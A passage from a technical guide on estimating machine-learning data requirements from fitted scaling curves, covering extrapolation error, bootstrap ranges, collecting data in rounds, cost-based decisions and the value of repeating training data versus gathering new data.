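The previous section fitted several curves to the five invented losses between 1 and 16 million samples. The next table lists the dataset size, in millions of samples, at which each curve reaches each of three target losses. The power laws with other floors come from the same straight-line fits as before, plus a new fit with a floor of 1.1.

| Curve | Target 1.5 | Target 1.2 | Target 0.95 |
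|---|---|---|---|
| True curve (floor 1.0) | 10.1 | 214 | never |
| Power law without a floor | 10.2 | 66 | 460 |
| Log-linear | 10.1 | 45 | 150 |
| Exponential with a floor | 8.5 | never | never |
| Power law, floor 0.5 | 10.2 | 82 | 1,100 |
| Power law, floor 0.8 | 10.1 | 116 | 8,300 |
| Power law, floor 1.1 | 10.0 | 490 | never |
| Power law, floor 1.2 | 9.9 | never | never |

All the power laws fit the five points to within 0.022. For a target of 1.5, which lies inside the measured range, their estimates agree to within 3 percent, so the curve is much safer for estimating values between measured sizes than beyond them. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fitted a power law with a floor and used it only between measured sizes, so it did not matter whether the curve held at larger ones.

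For a target loss of 1.2, the estimates range from 45 million samples to no amount being enough. A team that trusted the power law without a floor would collect 50 million new samples, quadrupling its dataset to 66 million, and get a loss of about 1.28, still well above the target.

The target of 0.95 is below the true floor, so no dataset is large enough to reach it. The power law without a floor still gives a finite estimate of about 460 million samples, but at that size the real loss would be about 1.16. The team can't see this error from the calculation, because a curve that falls to zero eventually reaches every positive target. The log-linear curve has the same defect and gives an even smaller estimate.

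Combining constants from different fits causes another error. The planning formula of Wickrema and colleagues can lead to this error, because it includes a floor but their exponent comes from a fit without one. In the invented example, the same error would mean using a floor of 1.0 with an exponent of 0.12. Going from a loss of 1.435 to 1.2 would then seem to take more than 10 billion samples, about 50 times the true number.

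*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted loss against model size for six of the Pythia language models, with and without a floor, and the two exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. Halving an exponent squares the factor by which the data has to grow, so a factor of 3 becomes 9. A team should therefore take E, B and β from the same fit and not replace any of them with a published value.

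### How a small error in the loss grows

The formula for D* also gives the size of the error. Taking logarithms of both sides, with L as the target, gives ln D = (ln B − ln(L − E))/β. Differentiating with respect to L gives:

dD/D = −dL/(β(L − E))

The left side is the relative change in the data requirement, and dL is a small change in the loss. The minus sign is there because a lower loss needs more data. The denominator contains the exponent, which is usually small, and the reducible loss at the target, which shrinks as the target approaches the floor. A small value of either makes the error in the data requirement larger.

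At the example's target of 1.2, β(L − E) is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A 1 percent error in the loss is 0.012, so the data requirement is off by about 0.012/0.06, or 20 percent. The table repeats this calculation for other targets. Its last column gives the exact answers when the target moves up or down by 1 percent, which has the same effect as a curve that is 1 percent off.

| Target loss | Data requirement (millions) | Change for a 1% error, by the formula | Exact range (millions) |
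|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 21 | 12% | 19 to 24 |
| 1.20 | 214 | 20% | 176 to 263 |
| 1.10 | 2,150 | 37% | 1,520 to 3,180 |
| 1.05 | 21,700 | 70% | 11,500 to 47,600 |
| 1.01 | 4.6 million | 337% | 450,000 to never |

The formula holds only for small changes, so it fails in the last row. The exact ranges extend further above the estimate than below it. So even if errors in both directions seem equally likely, a curve that is too optimistic underestimates the data needed by more than one that is too pessimistic overestimates it.

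A team that has the plot but not the constants can still estimate how an error in the loss affects the data requirement. The team can read the slope of the total loss, given earlier as β(L − E)/L, from the plot's logarithmic axes. A 1 percent error in the loss changes the data requirement by about 1 percent divided by that slope. The change is about 11 percent for the web text of Kaplan and colleagues, where the slope is 0.095, and about a third for the satellite images, where it is 0.03.

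A fitted curve describes the typical loss, so even with a perfect curve, a single run on D* samples would miss the target about half the time. The same calculation gives the extra data needed for a safety margin. If losses vary by 0.02 between runs and the team aims for 1.18 instead of 1.20, the requirement rises from 214 to 304 million samples.

An error in the exponent matters more the further the target is from the measured range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes this point about loss forecasts, whose uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance. For data requirements, the logarithm of the growth factor is inversely proportional to the exponent. If the true exponent is 0.27 and the fit gives 0.30, a true growth factor of 1.5 is estimated as 1.44, but a factor of 167 is estimated as 100, and a factor of about 2,150 as 1,000.

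In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on real image classifiers. Their classifier needed about 900,000 ImageNet photos to reach 67 percent accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to runs on up to 600,000 photos. The curves' accuracy predictions at 900,000 photos were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the data needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000 photos, or 13 to 34 percent.

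Their results also show that the curve with the smallest forecast error can give the worst estimate of the data needed. When they fitted the curves to only a tenth of ImageNet, one based on the arctangent function had a typical error of 3 points, against 17 to 60 for the others. But solving it for the 67 percent target gave about 4.5 million photos, five times too many. This is probably because the arctangent flattens early, so a small error in accuracy near its ceiling becomes a large error in dataset size. The extrapolation test should therefore also include a data requirement. A team can fit the curve to the smaller sizes, solve it for the loss measured at the largest size, and check whether the answer is close to that size.

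### Turning many fits into a range

A single number for D* leaves out all of this and tends to be too low. In simulations where a team could collect data only once, Mahmood and colleagues found that power-law, logarithmic and algebraic-root curves underestimated the amount of data needed on nearly all their datasets.

In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022), Mahmood and colleagues therefore estimate a distribution of data requirements:

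1. Train on nested subsets and record the score at each size.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of these points and fit the curve to it. Mahmood and colleagues give each larger subset twice the weight of the one before, so the curve fits best near the current dataset size.
3. Solve the fitted curve for the target and keep the answer.
4. Repeat many times. The answers form the distribution.

The team can then read off quantiles. The median is the size at which half of the fitted curves have reached the target, and the 90 percent quantile is the size at which nine in ten have. If the team collects data only once and accepts a 10 percent risk of falling short, it collects up to the 90 percent quantile. In the follow-up paper's simulations, a single power-law estimate fell short in 36 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

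Each fitted curve should be solved separately, without combining the ends of the intervals for E and β. The floor E and exponent β rise and fall together, so a low floor paired with a high exponent gives a curve that fits badly. In the example, the fits with floors of 0.8 and 1.1 need 116 million and 490 million samples to reach a loss of 1.2. Swapping their exponents would change these estimates to 59 million and 3.1 billion.

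With only a few dataset sizes, the bootstrap range can be far too narrow. Cagnetta and colleagues call resampling three points "essentially degenerate". In that case, the team should instead solve the curves from the noise-based method in the previous section.

The estimate of how much more data is needed can have a wide range. *M3* (2026) describes a model of trading in financial markets, with 20 runs at five model sizes and four amounts of training data. The exponent on data is 0.312, with a 95 percent bootstrap interval from 0.193 to 0.456. Halving the data term would take about 9 times as many tokens by the best estimate, but the interval gives a range from 4.6 to 36 times. The interval leaves out variation between repeated runs because each combination of model size and data amount was run only once.

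The bootstrap also assumes that the formula is right. To avoid relying on one formula, Mahmood and colleagues solved eight in *How Much More Data Do I Need?* and used the smallest and largest answers as bounds. For image classification, the true requirement fell between them more than 80 percent of the time. For 3D object detection, it did so in 83 to 91 percent of cases, but the average upper bound was between 27 and 41 times the true requirement. A range that wide can't be used to set a budget, though its lower end can still show that a project is too expensive.

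*Ambiguous Fits* searches for every set of constants that fits the data about equally well. On four published collections of language-model runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's result differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing needed to reach the same loss. Because the comparison kept 20 tokens per parameter, computing grows with the square of the tokens. These factors therefore correspond to about 4 to 12 times as many tokens. They apply to a loss far outside the data, because the search used predictions for 300 times the largest computing budget.

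### When the target is near the floor

Some fitted curves will have a floor above the target, so they give no finite estimate of the data needed. The team has to count these curves as infinite, because dropping them would leave only the optimistic curves and make the range look narrower and lower than it is. If 30 of 200 curves never reach the target, the upper end of a 90 percent range is infinite, and the team should report the median together with the share of curves that fail. An average is useless here because a single such curve makes it infinite.

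The *M3* fit estimates the floor at 5.370, with a 95 percent interval from 4.972 to 5.562. A target of 5.45 is above the best estimate, so the formula gives a finite data requirement. But the target is also inside the interval, and a substantial share of the equally plausible curves would never reach it. Such a target is best reported as possibly unreachable, with the finite estimate as the favourable case.

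One fitted floor above the target loss doesn't show that the target is impossible, because a high fitted floor may only mean that the curve bends in the measured range. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) simulated error curves whose true floor was exactly zero and fitted a power law with a floor to them. Depending on the shape of the simulated curve, the fitted floor ranged from about 1 to 98 percent of the lowest error on the curve. Ignatov studied resources such as computing and model size, not unique samples, but the formula is the same.

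Adding more runs in the same range does not remove the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared several independent fits, each based on 128 runs of small models. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely. The paper concludes that these estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten. *Skaling* describes a partial remedy of fitting the differences between losses, where the floor cancels out, and estimating the floor afterwards. For the Chinchilla formula, this cut the error of far extrapolations from 2.46 to 0.79 percent on one collection of runs and from 5.17 to 3.67 percent on another.

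A fitted floor can also come from a model that is too small, so the team should test a larger one before giving up on the target or ordering more data.

When the range for D* is too wide to use, the team can instead forecast the loss for a dataset it could afford. In the invented example, the power laws with floors from 0 to 1.2 give completely different estimates of the data needed for a loss of 1.2. But they all predict a loss between 1.31 and 1.38 for 32 million samples, twice the current dataset, and the true value is 1.35.

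## Collecting data in rounds when the estimate is uncertain

A team that is unsure how much data it needs can collect part of the estimated amount, train on the larger dataset, add the result to the curve and estimate again. Medical researchers have extrapolated learning curves to choose sample sizes since at least 2012, with variable accuracy according to the review *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026). *How Much More Data Do I Need?* by Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues made this extrapolation a procedure with several rounds, and later studies build on it.

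### The procedure

The team has an initial dataset, a target score that its model does not yet reach, and a maximum number of rounds. It wants the smallest dataset that reaches the target within those rounds. Collecting too much data wastes money on labels. If a street image shows ten cars and an annotator needs 15 to 40 seconds to outline each one, 100,000 images take 170 to 460 days of non-stop work. Collecting too little means starting another round, which for a driving dataset means sending out a fleet of drivers again.

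The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train on nested subsets of the initial data and record the score at each size.
2. Fit a curve to the scores.
3. Solve the curve for the target and collect data up to that size.
4. Train on all the data. If the model meets the target, stop.
5. Otherwise add the new point to the others and return to step 2, until no rounds are left.

Mahmood and colleagues work with scores such as accuracy, which rise with more data, rather than validation loss. The steps are the same for a loss, except that the team looks for the dataset size at which the curve falls to the target. The error sizes that Mahmood and colleagues report do not apply to loss, because exponents differ between metrics.

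The invented curve from the previous sections, L = 1 + D^(−0.3) with D in millions, shows what the rounds do. The team has 16 million samples and wants a loss of 1.2, which takes 214 million. It fits a power law without a floor, the wrong formula, and refits after each round:

| Round | Dataset size after collecting (millions) | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 1.272 |
| 2 | 137 | 1.228 |
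| 3 | 169 | 1.215 |
| 4 | 186 | 1.208 |
| 5 | 196 | 1.205 |

With one round, the team would stop at 36 percent of the required data. After five rounds it has 92 percent, even though it never corrected the formula, because the curve extrapolates over a shorter distance each time. The curve is still slightly too optimistic, so every estimate is too low and the team never quite reaches the requirement.

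### Results on seven vision tasks

Mahmood and colleagues tested the procedure on three image-classification datasets, two object-detection tasks and two segmentation tasks, in which the model assigns a class to every part of a scene. They started from 10 percent of each dataset, or 20 percent for one detection task. They simulated data collection by training models on portions of each complete dataset, joining the measured scores with straight lines, and using those lines to estimate the score at any dataset size.

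They compared a power law, a logarithm, an arctangent and a fourth curve called the algebraic root. Most curves were either too optimistic or too pessimistic over the whole range. Across 21 combinations of task and starting size, the arctangent was among the two most pessimistic curves 19 times, and the power law never was. They attribute this to the arctangent flattening towards a ceiling, while the power law as they fitted it can rise without limit. In one test with a larger image classifier, the power law's average error was 276 points on a 100-point scale.

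A small error in the score does not guarantee a good estimate of the data needed. In the previous section's ImageNet example, the arctangent had the smallest score error, but its estimate was five times the number of photos needed.

The next table gives the power law results. Each entry is the final dataset's size divided by the size the target required, so 1 is exactly enough. Mahmood and colleagues tried many targets, and the table shows the lowest ratio among them. The last three columns include a correction factor, which the next part explains.

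| Task | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 1 round, corrected | 3 rounds, corrected | 5 rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet (photos) | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| VOC (finding objects) | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.75 | 2.03 |
| BDD100K (segmenting street scenes) | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.76 | 1.48 |
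| nuScenes (segmenting a bird's-eye view) | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.42 | 1.07 |

Collecting data in one round based on the power law gave about half of what the hardest target needed on every task except VOC. Most of the improvement from adding rounds came by the third. Even after five rounds, the power law, the logarithm and the algebraic root all fell short on ImageNet for targets above 62 percent accuracy.

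These results depend on the assumptions that the model and the source of the data stay the same between rounds, and that the score rises smoothly, with smaller gains each time. Either assumption may fail in a real project. The score did not always rise this way even for VOC and BDD100K, and Yan and colleagues found many more exceptions on tabular data.

### The correction factor

Because the optimistic curves predictably fall short, Mahmood and colleagues add a fixed number of points, the correction factor, to the target score before solving the curve for the required dataset size. To choose the correction, they simulate the whole procedure on CIFAR-10, a dataset they already have in full, and raise the correction until the simulation meets every target. They do this separately for each curve and each number of rounds, then apply the resulting corrections to new tasks.

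Collecting data in five rounds with any of the three optimistic curves yields 1.03 to 2.5 times the required amount at every target. Mahmood and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, using an optimistic curve and a correction.

The correction can fail badly when all the data is collected in one round. On the nuScenes segmentation task, the uncorrected power law collected 58 percent of the required data, and the corrected one collected almost 25 times too much. A correction for a single round has to cover a much larger error, and the size of that error is specific to the task. In the invented example, the power law needs a correction of 0.13 to reach 214 million samples in one round. By the fifth round, a correction of 0.01 is enough, since aiming for a loss of 1.19 gives 218 million samples and an actual loss of 1.199. A team that reused the correction of 0.13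 for an easier target of 1.30, which takes 55 million samples, would collect 96 million in one round. On a flatter curve, the same correction would add far more unneeded data.

For the last round, when a shortfall is no longer acceptable, Mahmood and colleagues suggest using the bounds from the previous section, which are the smallest and largest estimates among all the curves. For 3D object detection, the lower bound was much closer to the true requirement than the upper bound, averaging 56 to 76 percent of it.

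### Weighing the cost of samples against missing the target

The correction factor does not account for the cost of data or of missing the target. A team that would lose little by missing its target should take more risk than one that would lose a contract. In their follow-up, *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Mahmood and colleagues add a cost c for each sample and a penalty P for ending without the target score. Their example is a startup that pays $1 per image and loses an expected profit of $1 million if its object detector is not good enough within five years.

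The method starts from the distribution of data requirements described in the previous section, here taken from 500 bootstrap curves and smoothed into a function F(D), the probability that D samples are enough. With one round, the expected cost of growing the dataset from D_now to D is:

c·(D − D_now) + P·(1 − F(D))

Setting the derivative to zero gives f(D) = c/P, where f is the slope of F. The team keeps buying as long as the next sample raises the chance of success by more than c/P, which is one in a million for the startup.

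Suppose a team has 20,000 samples, each new one costs $1, and missing the target costs $100,000. Its fitted curves give the chances in the second column:

| Dataset size D | Chance that D is enough | Cost of new samples | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 40,000 | 40% | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 50,000 | 60% | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
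| 60,000 | 75% | $40,000 | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| 70,000 | 84% | $50,000 | $16,000 | $66,000 |
| 80,000 | 90% | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |

The best choice among these is 60,000 samples, with a 25 percent risk of falling short. Going from 50,000 to 60,000 costs $10,000 and removes 15 points of risk, worth $15,000. The next 10,000 samples remove only 9 points, worth $9,000. With a penalty of $300,000, the team should collect 80,000 samples. With a penalty of $30,000, it should collect nothing, because even 40,000 samples would bring the total to $38,000, more than the penalty itself.

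With two rounds, the team pays for the second only if the first was not enough. If it goes to 50,000 and then, if necessary, to 80,000, the expected cost is $52,000. This includes $30,000 for the first round, $12,000 for a 40 percent chance of needing a second $30,000 round, and $10,000 in expected penalties. That is $13,000 less than the best single round, and the final risk of falling short drops from 25 to 10 percent. The method doesn't include a fixed cost for starting a round, so the team has to compare the $13,000 with the cost of hiring, training and waiting a second time.

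A few rounds also bring much of the benefit in a related theoretical problem. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies a learner that must do well on k different sources of data and can choose after each round which ones to sample. In one setting, the number of samples it needs with r rounds grows as k raised to a power proportional to 1/r. If that power were exactly 1/r, the factor for 64 sources would be 64 with one round, 8 with two and 4 with three.

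Mahmood and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, again in simulation. The table shows how often each approach ended without the target, and how much more than the minimum the cost-based method spent when it succeeded:

| Dataset | Power law alone, 1 round | Cost-based, 1 round | Power law alone, 5 rounds | Cost-based, 5 rounds | Extra spending, cost-based, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
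| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 60% | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 4% | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 99% | 37% | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| BDD100K | 77% | 12% | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| nuScenes | 95% | 52% | 62% | 0% | 4% |
| VOC | 36% | 25% | 6% | 0% | 84% |

For CIFAR-10, the penalty equalled the price of 10 million images, 200 times the whole dataset, so collecting too much was almost always better than missing the target. The method still fell short in 60 percent of one-round cases because the 500 curves were too optimistic as a group, and F assigned too little probability to the true requirement. A higher penalty cannot fix that, but a second round can, because it adds a measured point outside the old range.

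*A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) predicts a distribution of scores at each dataset size, rather than a distribution of the dataset size needed to reach a target score. If the score only rises with more data, the chance that it exceeds the target at size D is the same F(D), so a team can use either distribution in the cost formula. Predicting scores also avoids the infinite data estimates that arise when a fitted curve never reaches the target.

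The cost-based method also works for two kinds of data with different prices. For street scenes, Mahmood and colleagues combined labelled images with unlabelled ones that cost between 0.5 and 10 percent as much. After five rounds, their method missed the target in 2 to 9 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 21 percent for the power law alone. With a single round, the data it selected sometimes cost far more than necessary, up to about 14 times the minimum.

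### When the pilot has only a few samples per class

A model pre-trained on a large general dataset can start learning a new task from very few examples. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) studied pilots with about five images per class. Starting from so few images, the error falls slowly at first and then faster, so its curve on a log-log plot bends downwards before it becomes straight. A power law fitted to the slow part overestimates how much data is needed, whereas Mahmood and colleagues found that fits to larger pilots underestimate it.

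More rounds do not help in this case, because they only correct estimates that are too low. A team that collects 12 times too much data in the first round meets its target and stops.

Jain and colleagues change the curve and the size of each round. Their piecewise power law describes the logarithm of the error as a quadratic function of log n up to a switching point N, and as a straight line beyond it. The two parts must have the same value and slope at N, so the curve has four constants. Five points are too few to find N reliably, so a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts it from the learning curves of other datasets.

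The uncertainty of the fit limits the size of each round. The team collects data only up to the dataset size at which three standard deviations of the predicted score reach a threshold, such as 5 points, even if the curve predicts that reaching the target will take more data. It then trains the model, refits the curve and repeats the process. In the paper's leading example, the power law's estimate was 12 times the required data and the piecewise curve's was 1.9 times. With the limit, the piecewise curve led to 1.2 times the required data, collected in two rounds.

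The table shows how far above or below the requirement each approach's data collection ended after up to five rounds, as a multiple of the requirement. A value of 1 means the approach collected twice the data it needed, and a negative value means it collected too little.

| Dataset | Power law | Piecewise, no limit | Piecewise, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 8.4 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 38.8 | 69.6 | 1.0 |
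| iCassava (plant diseases) | 1.7 | 89.3 | 0.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

On several datasets the new curve alone did worse than the power law, and the improvement came from the limit on round size. On average, though, the curve predicted scores better, with an error of 5.8 points against 9.2 over 16 classification datasets. Jain and colleagues report that their full method cuts the error in the data estimate by 76 percent for classification and 91 percent for detection. Those averages exclude the datasets on which the power law overshot by more than ten times, where the gain would look even larger. A team that does not want to train a random forest could still limit its rounds, for example by at most doubling the dataset each time.

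Jain and colleagues also repeated one of the earlier tests on CIFAR-10, with different subsets and training settings. Their power law had an error of 0.9 points, while Mahmood and colleagues had reported 39. The errors are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some of the early failures came from the fitting rather than the power law. Mahmood and colleagues started every fit from constants of 0 or 1, and with a single start the optimiser can get stuck at a poor fit.

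Zhao, Liang and Zou (2022), in *Data Budgeting for Machine Learning*, learned to predict data needs from other datasets instead of fitting a formula. They collected 383 tabular datasets, took a pilot of 50 to 200 rows from each, and measured a short learning curve within the pilot, averaged over 500 random splits. A model trained on the other datasets then used this curve to predict which of five ranges contained the number of rows needed for 99 percent of the final performance. It chose the right range 40 to 46 percent of the time, while a power law did so 18 to 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Their power law was at a disadvantage because it assumed that the score would reach 1 with enough data. When predicting the final performance from a pilot of 200 rows, it did nearly as well as the learned model. Learning from other datasets is therefore most useful when the pilot is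 tiny and the team has many similar past projects.

### Newer tests

Research since 2024 has mostly tested single steps of the procedure, such as the first estimate. *How Much Data are Enough?* (2024) applied the algorithm and its four curves to outlining structures in brain scans, using pilots of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cases. It reports that 20 cases are enough for a prediction. But each curve has three constants, so fitting it to four points leaves almost no data to check the fit.

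*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted power laws to chest X-ray classifiers and found that the slope at about 50 examples correlates strongly with final performance. A hospital can use a correlation across diseases to choose which ones to label further, but the correlation does not show that the predicted performance for any one disease is accurate.

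A forecast's interval can understate its uncertainty, as a November 2026 study shows. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to pick one option from a list, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model wrote all 2,818 training rows. Accuracy rose from 69.4 percent before training to 86.9 percent with all of them. According to their fitted curve, two more percentage points would take 2.0 times as many rows, with a bootstrap interval of 1.9 to 2.2.

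The same curve puts the highest possible accuracy at 99.9 percent. That is too high, because a second language model disagreed with the labels on 3.5 percent of the test items. A curve with a ceiling of 94 percent fits almost as well. Its typical error is 1.34 points instead of 1.19, and chance alone moves a single run by about 1 point. If both curves have the same slope at 2,818 rows, gaining two more points would take 2.0 times the data on the first curve and 2.1 times on the second. Gaining five more points would take about 8 times the data on the first and 16 times on the second. The team can therefore use either curve to plan the next round, but not the whole project.

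The training code also has to stay the same between rounds. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, 127 graduate students ran the same written protocol with the same random seed, but their exponents for the same model and dataset still differed by about 14 percent because they handled details such as missing values differently. A shift of that size in the exponent can turn an estimate of 10 times as much data into anything from 7.5 to 14.5 times. If someone rewrites the preprocessing between rounds, the team has to retrain the models behind the older points before refitting the curve.

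### Deciding when to stop

The algorithm stops as soon as one model meets the target, so a lucky run can end it too early. In the invented example, suppose losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The model trained on 169 million samples has an expected loss of 1.215, but its measured loss would be below 1.2 about one time in four. The chance that at least one of the first four rounds meets the target by luck is about 50 percent. Before stopping, the team should train a few more models on the same data with other seeds and average their losses, preferably on held-out samples not used for earlier decisions.

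Some projects have no fixed target and stop when more data no longer helps. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes nine rounds of labelling the grammar of medieval Latin documents. In each round a model proposed labels, a person corrected them, and the model trained on the result. Annotation ended when the annotator judged that the corrections were no longer teaching the model much. The share of labels that needed correcting had levelled off after round four. The study recommends this share as a stopping signal for small projects because it takes no extra work to measure and needs no separate test set. It shows only that progress has slowed, though, and it may also fall because a person who gets used to the model's proposals corrects fewer of its mistakes.

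A team can guard against wishful thinking by setting its rule for accepting a fitted curve before it collects any data. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), a study of motion-sensor data, did this with tolerances of 1 or 2 percent for tasks with two classes and 2 or 5 percent for tasks with more. But if no curve met the tolerance, the study used the best one anyway, which removes much of the protection. A stricter rule would be to collect another round of data in that case.

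Time can also limit data collection, since a new model is not in use while the company is still gathering data for it. *The Challenger* (2025) derives when a company should stop gathering data and switch to the new model, if that model's shortfall shrinks as t^(−α), where t is the time spent gathering data. The best waiting time grows as H^(1/(1+α)), where H is the length of the planning period. A rough argument gives the same result. One more day of data improves the model by an amount proportional to t^(−α−1), and the company benefits from that improvement for roughly H days. Setting this gain equal to a fixed cost per day of delay makes t^(1+α) proportional to H. A planning period ten times as long therefore justifies gathering data for 4.6 times as long if α = 0.5, but only 3.2 times as long if α = 1. The rule assumes that the company knows the curve, so in practice the company would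 have to update its estimate of α after each round.

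## Collecting new samples or training longer on the old ones

Before paying for more data, a team can train longer on the samples it has. At first, an extra epoch lowers the loss almost as much as new samples would. Later epochs help less, and eventually the model overfits, memorising the training samples so that its validation loss rises. How soon this happens depends on the model's size, the amount of unique data and the training method. Most of the evidence comes from language models.

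### Repeats as discounted new data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 epochs. They compared runs with the same total number of training tokens but different amounts of unique text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

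Their formula keeps the Chinchilla law but replaces the number of tokens with the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D_eff = D + D·R·(1 − e^(−r/R))

Here r is the number of extra epochs, T/D − 1, and R is a saturation constant estimated at about 15, so each pass counts for about 6 percent less than the one before. With 100 million unique tokens and four epochs, r is 3 and the model has 372 million effective tokens, close to the 400 million it saw. After 16 epochs it has seen 1.6 billion tokens, but they count as only 1.05 billion. With unlimited repetition, the effective total would approach 1.6 billion, or 16 times the unique text.

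The effective data is proportional to the amount of unique text, D, so doubling D doubles the effective data at any number of epochs. Doubling the epochs multiplies the effective data by a smaller factor each time, such as 1.77 from 4 to 8 epochs and 1.35 from 16 to 32.

In this formula the loss can level off but never rise. Muennighoff and colleagues, however, saw the loss rise in some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and left most of these runs out of the fit. They expected suitable regularisation to prevent the rise.

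### Adding a penalty for repeats

Lovelace and colleagues put overfitting into the formula. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. In their simplest version, a repeated token counts fully as training, but every extra epoch adds a cost:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β + P·r·N/D

The last term grows with the model's size and shrinks with the amount of unique text. P measures how poorly a training method handles repeated text. A fuller version gives r, N and D their own exponents. The fitted exponent on r is about 1.7, so each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before. On runs with repeated text, the fuller version explained 99 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, the figures were 96 and 87 percent.

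The published constants of the fuller version give these losses for a model with 250 million parameters:

| Unique tokens | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Best number of epochs | Loss at the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.39 | 3.60 | 3.95 | 7 | 3.51 |
| 200 million | 3.90 | 3.30 | 3.41 | 8 | 3.21 |
| 400 million | 3.54 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 9 | 3.00 |

Seven epochs on 100 million tokens gave a lower loss than one epoch on 400 million. A team that has trained for only one epoch should therefore repeat its data before buying more. After that, only new text improves this model. The first doubling of the text lowers the best loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, while the best number of epochs barely changes. Lovelace and colleagues score the model at the end of training, so a team that keeps its best checkpoint would avoid part of the rise in loss at 16 epochs.

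The penalty also depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent. In the fuller version, this lowers the best loss on 100 million tokens from 3.51 to 3.42, reached after 10 epochs. That is less than a third of the gain from doubling the text, but it requires no new data.

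Lovelace and colleagues recommend using extra computing power to train a larger model for fewer epochs than Muennighoff and colleagues do. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each group's formula gave for 500 million unique tokens and the same computing budget. The model from Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula had 950 million parameters, trained for 7 epochs and reached a loss of 2.96. The model from Lovelace and colleagues' formula had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 epochs and reached a loss of 2.88.

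They trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues took from DeepMind's Chinchilla runs, which used differently processed text. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. Refitting the constants to those runs raised the figure to 99 percent, and the effective-data formula then also recommended larger models.

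### How the value of a repeat changes with scale

Qin and colleagues kept the idea of effective data but found that the saturation constant is not constant. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, added repeats, and fitted

R = K·(D/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41)

with ln K = 10.93. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R is about 19 for the 14-million-parameter model and about 4 for the 600-million-parameter one. Unlimited repetition would therefore be worth up to 20 times the unique text for the small model but only 5 times for the large one. R also falls as the text per parameter grows.

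They call a run compute-bound if more repeats would still lower the loss, data-bound if the repeats have saturated and only new text would help, and model-bound if neither would help. Extrapolating the fit, they find that training for four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should repeat less. The extrapolation goes well beyond their largest model. When they fitted the formula to the two smallest sizes and predicted the others, the typical error was about 8 percent of the loss, which is as large as many of the gains a team would be comparing.

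In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeats more directly. For each model size, they trained single-epoch models on increasing amounts of fresh text. They then trained models on repeated text and looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If four epochs on 100 million tokens give the same loss as 340 million fresh tokens, the 300 million repeated tokens were worth 240 million fresh ones, or 0.8 each. Their main experiment had five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, up to 16 epochs, and 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, including repeats.

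A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text in every setting. The average value of repeats dropped to one half after about 2.7·(T/N)^0.24 epochs, which is roughly five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Model size made almost no difference to this number. Compared with training on equally many fresh tokens, the extra loss was

0.0203·z^1.07, where z = r·N/D

The loss here is in bits per byte of text, another unit for cross-entropy. Lovelace and colleagues use the same combination, z, in their penalty. The two groups used different training methods and text, so their agreement is good evidence for this combination.

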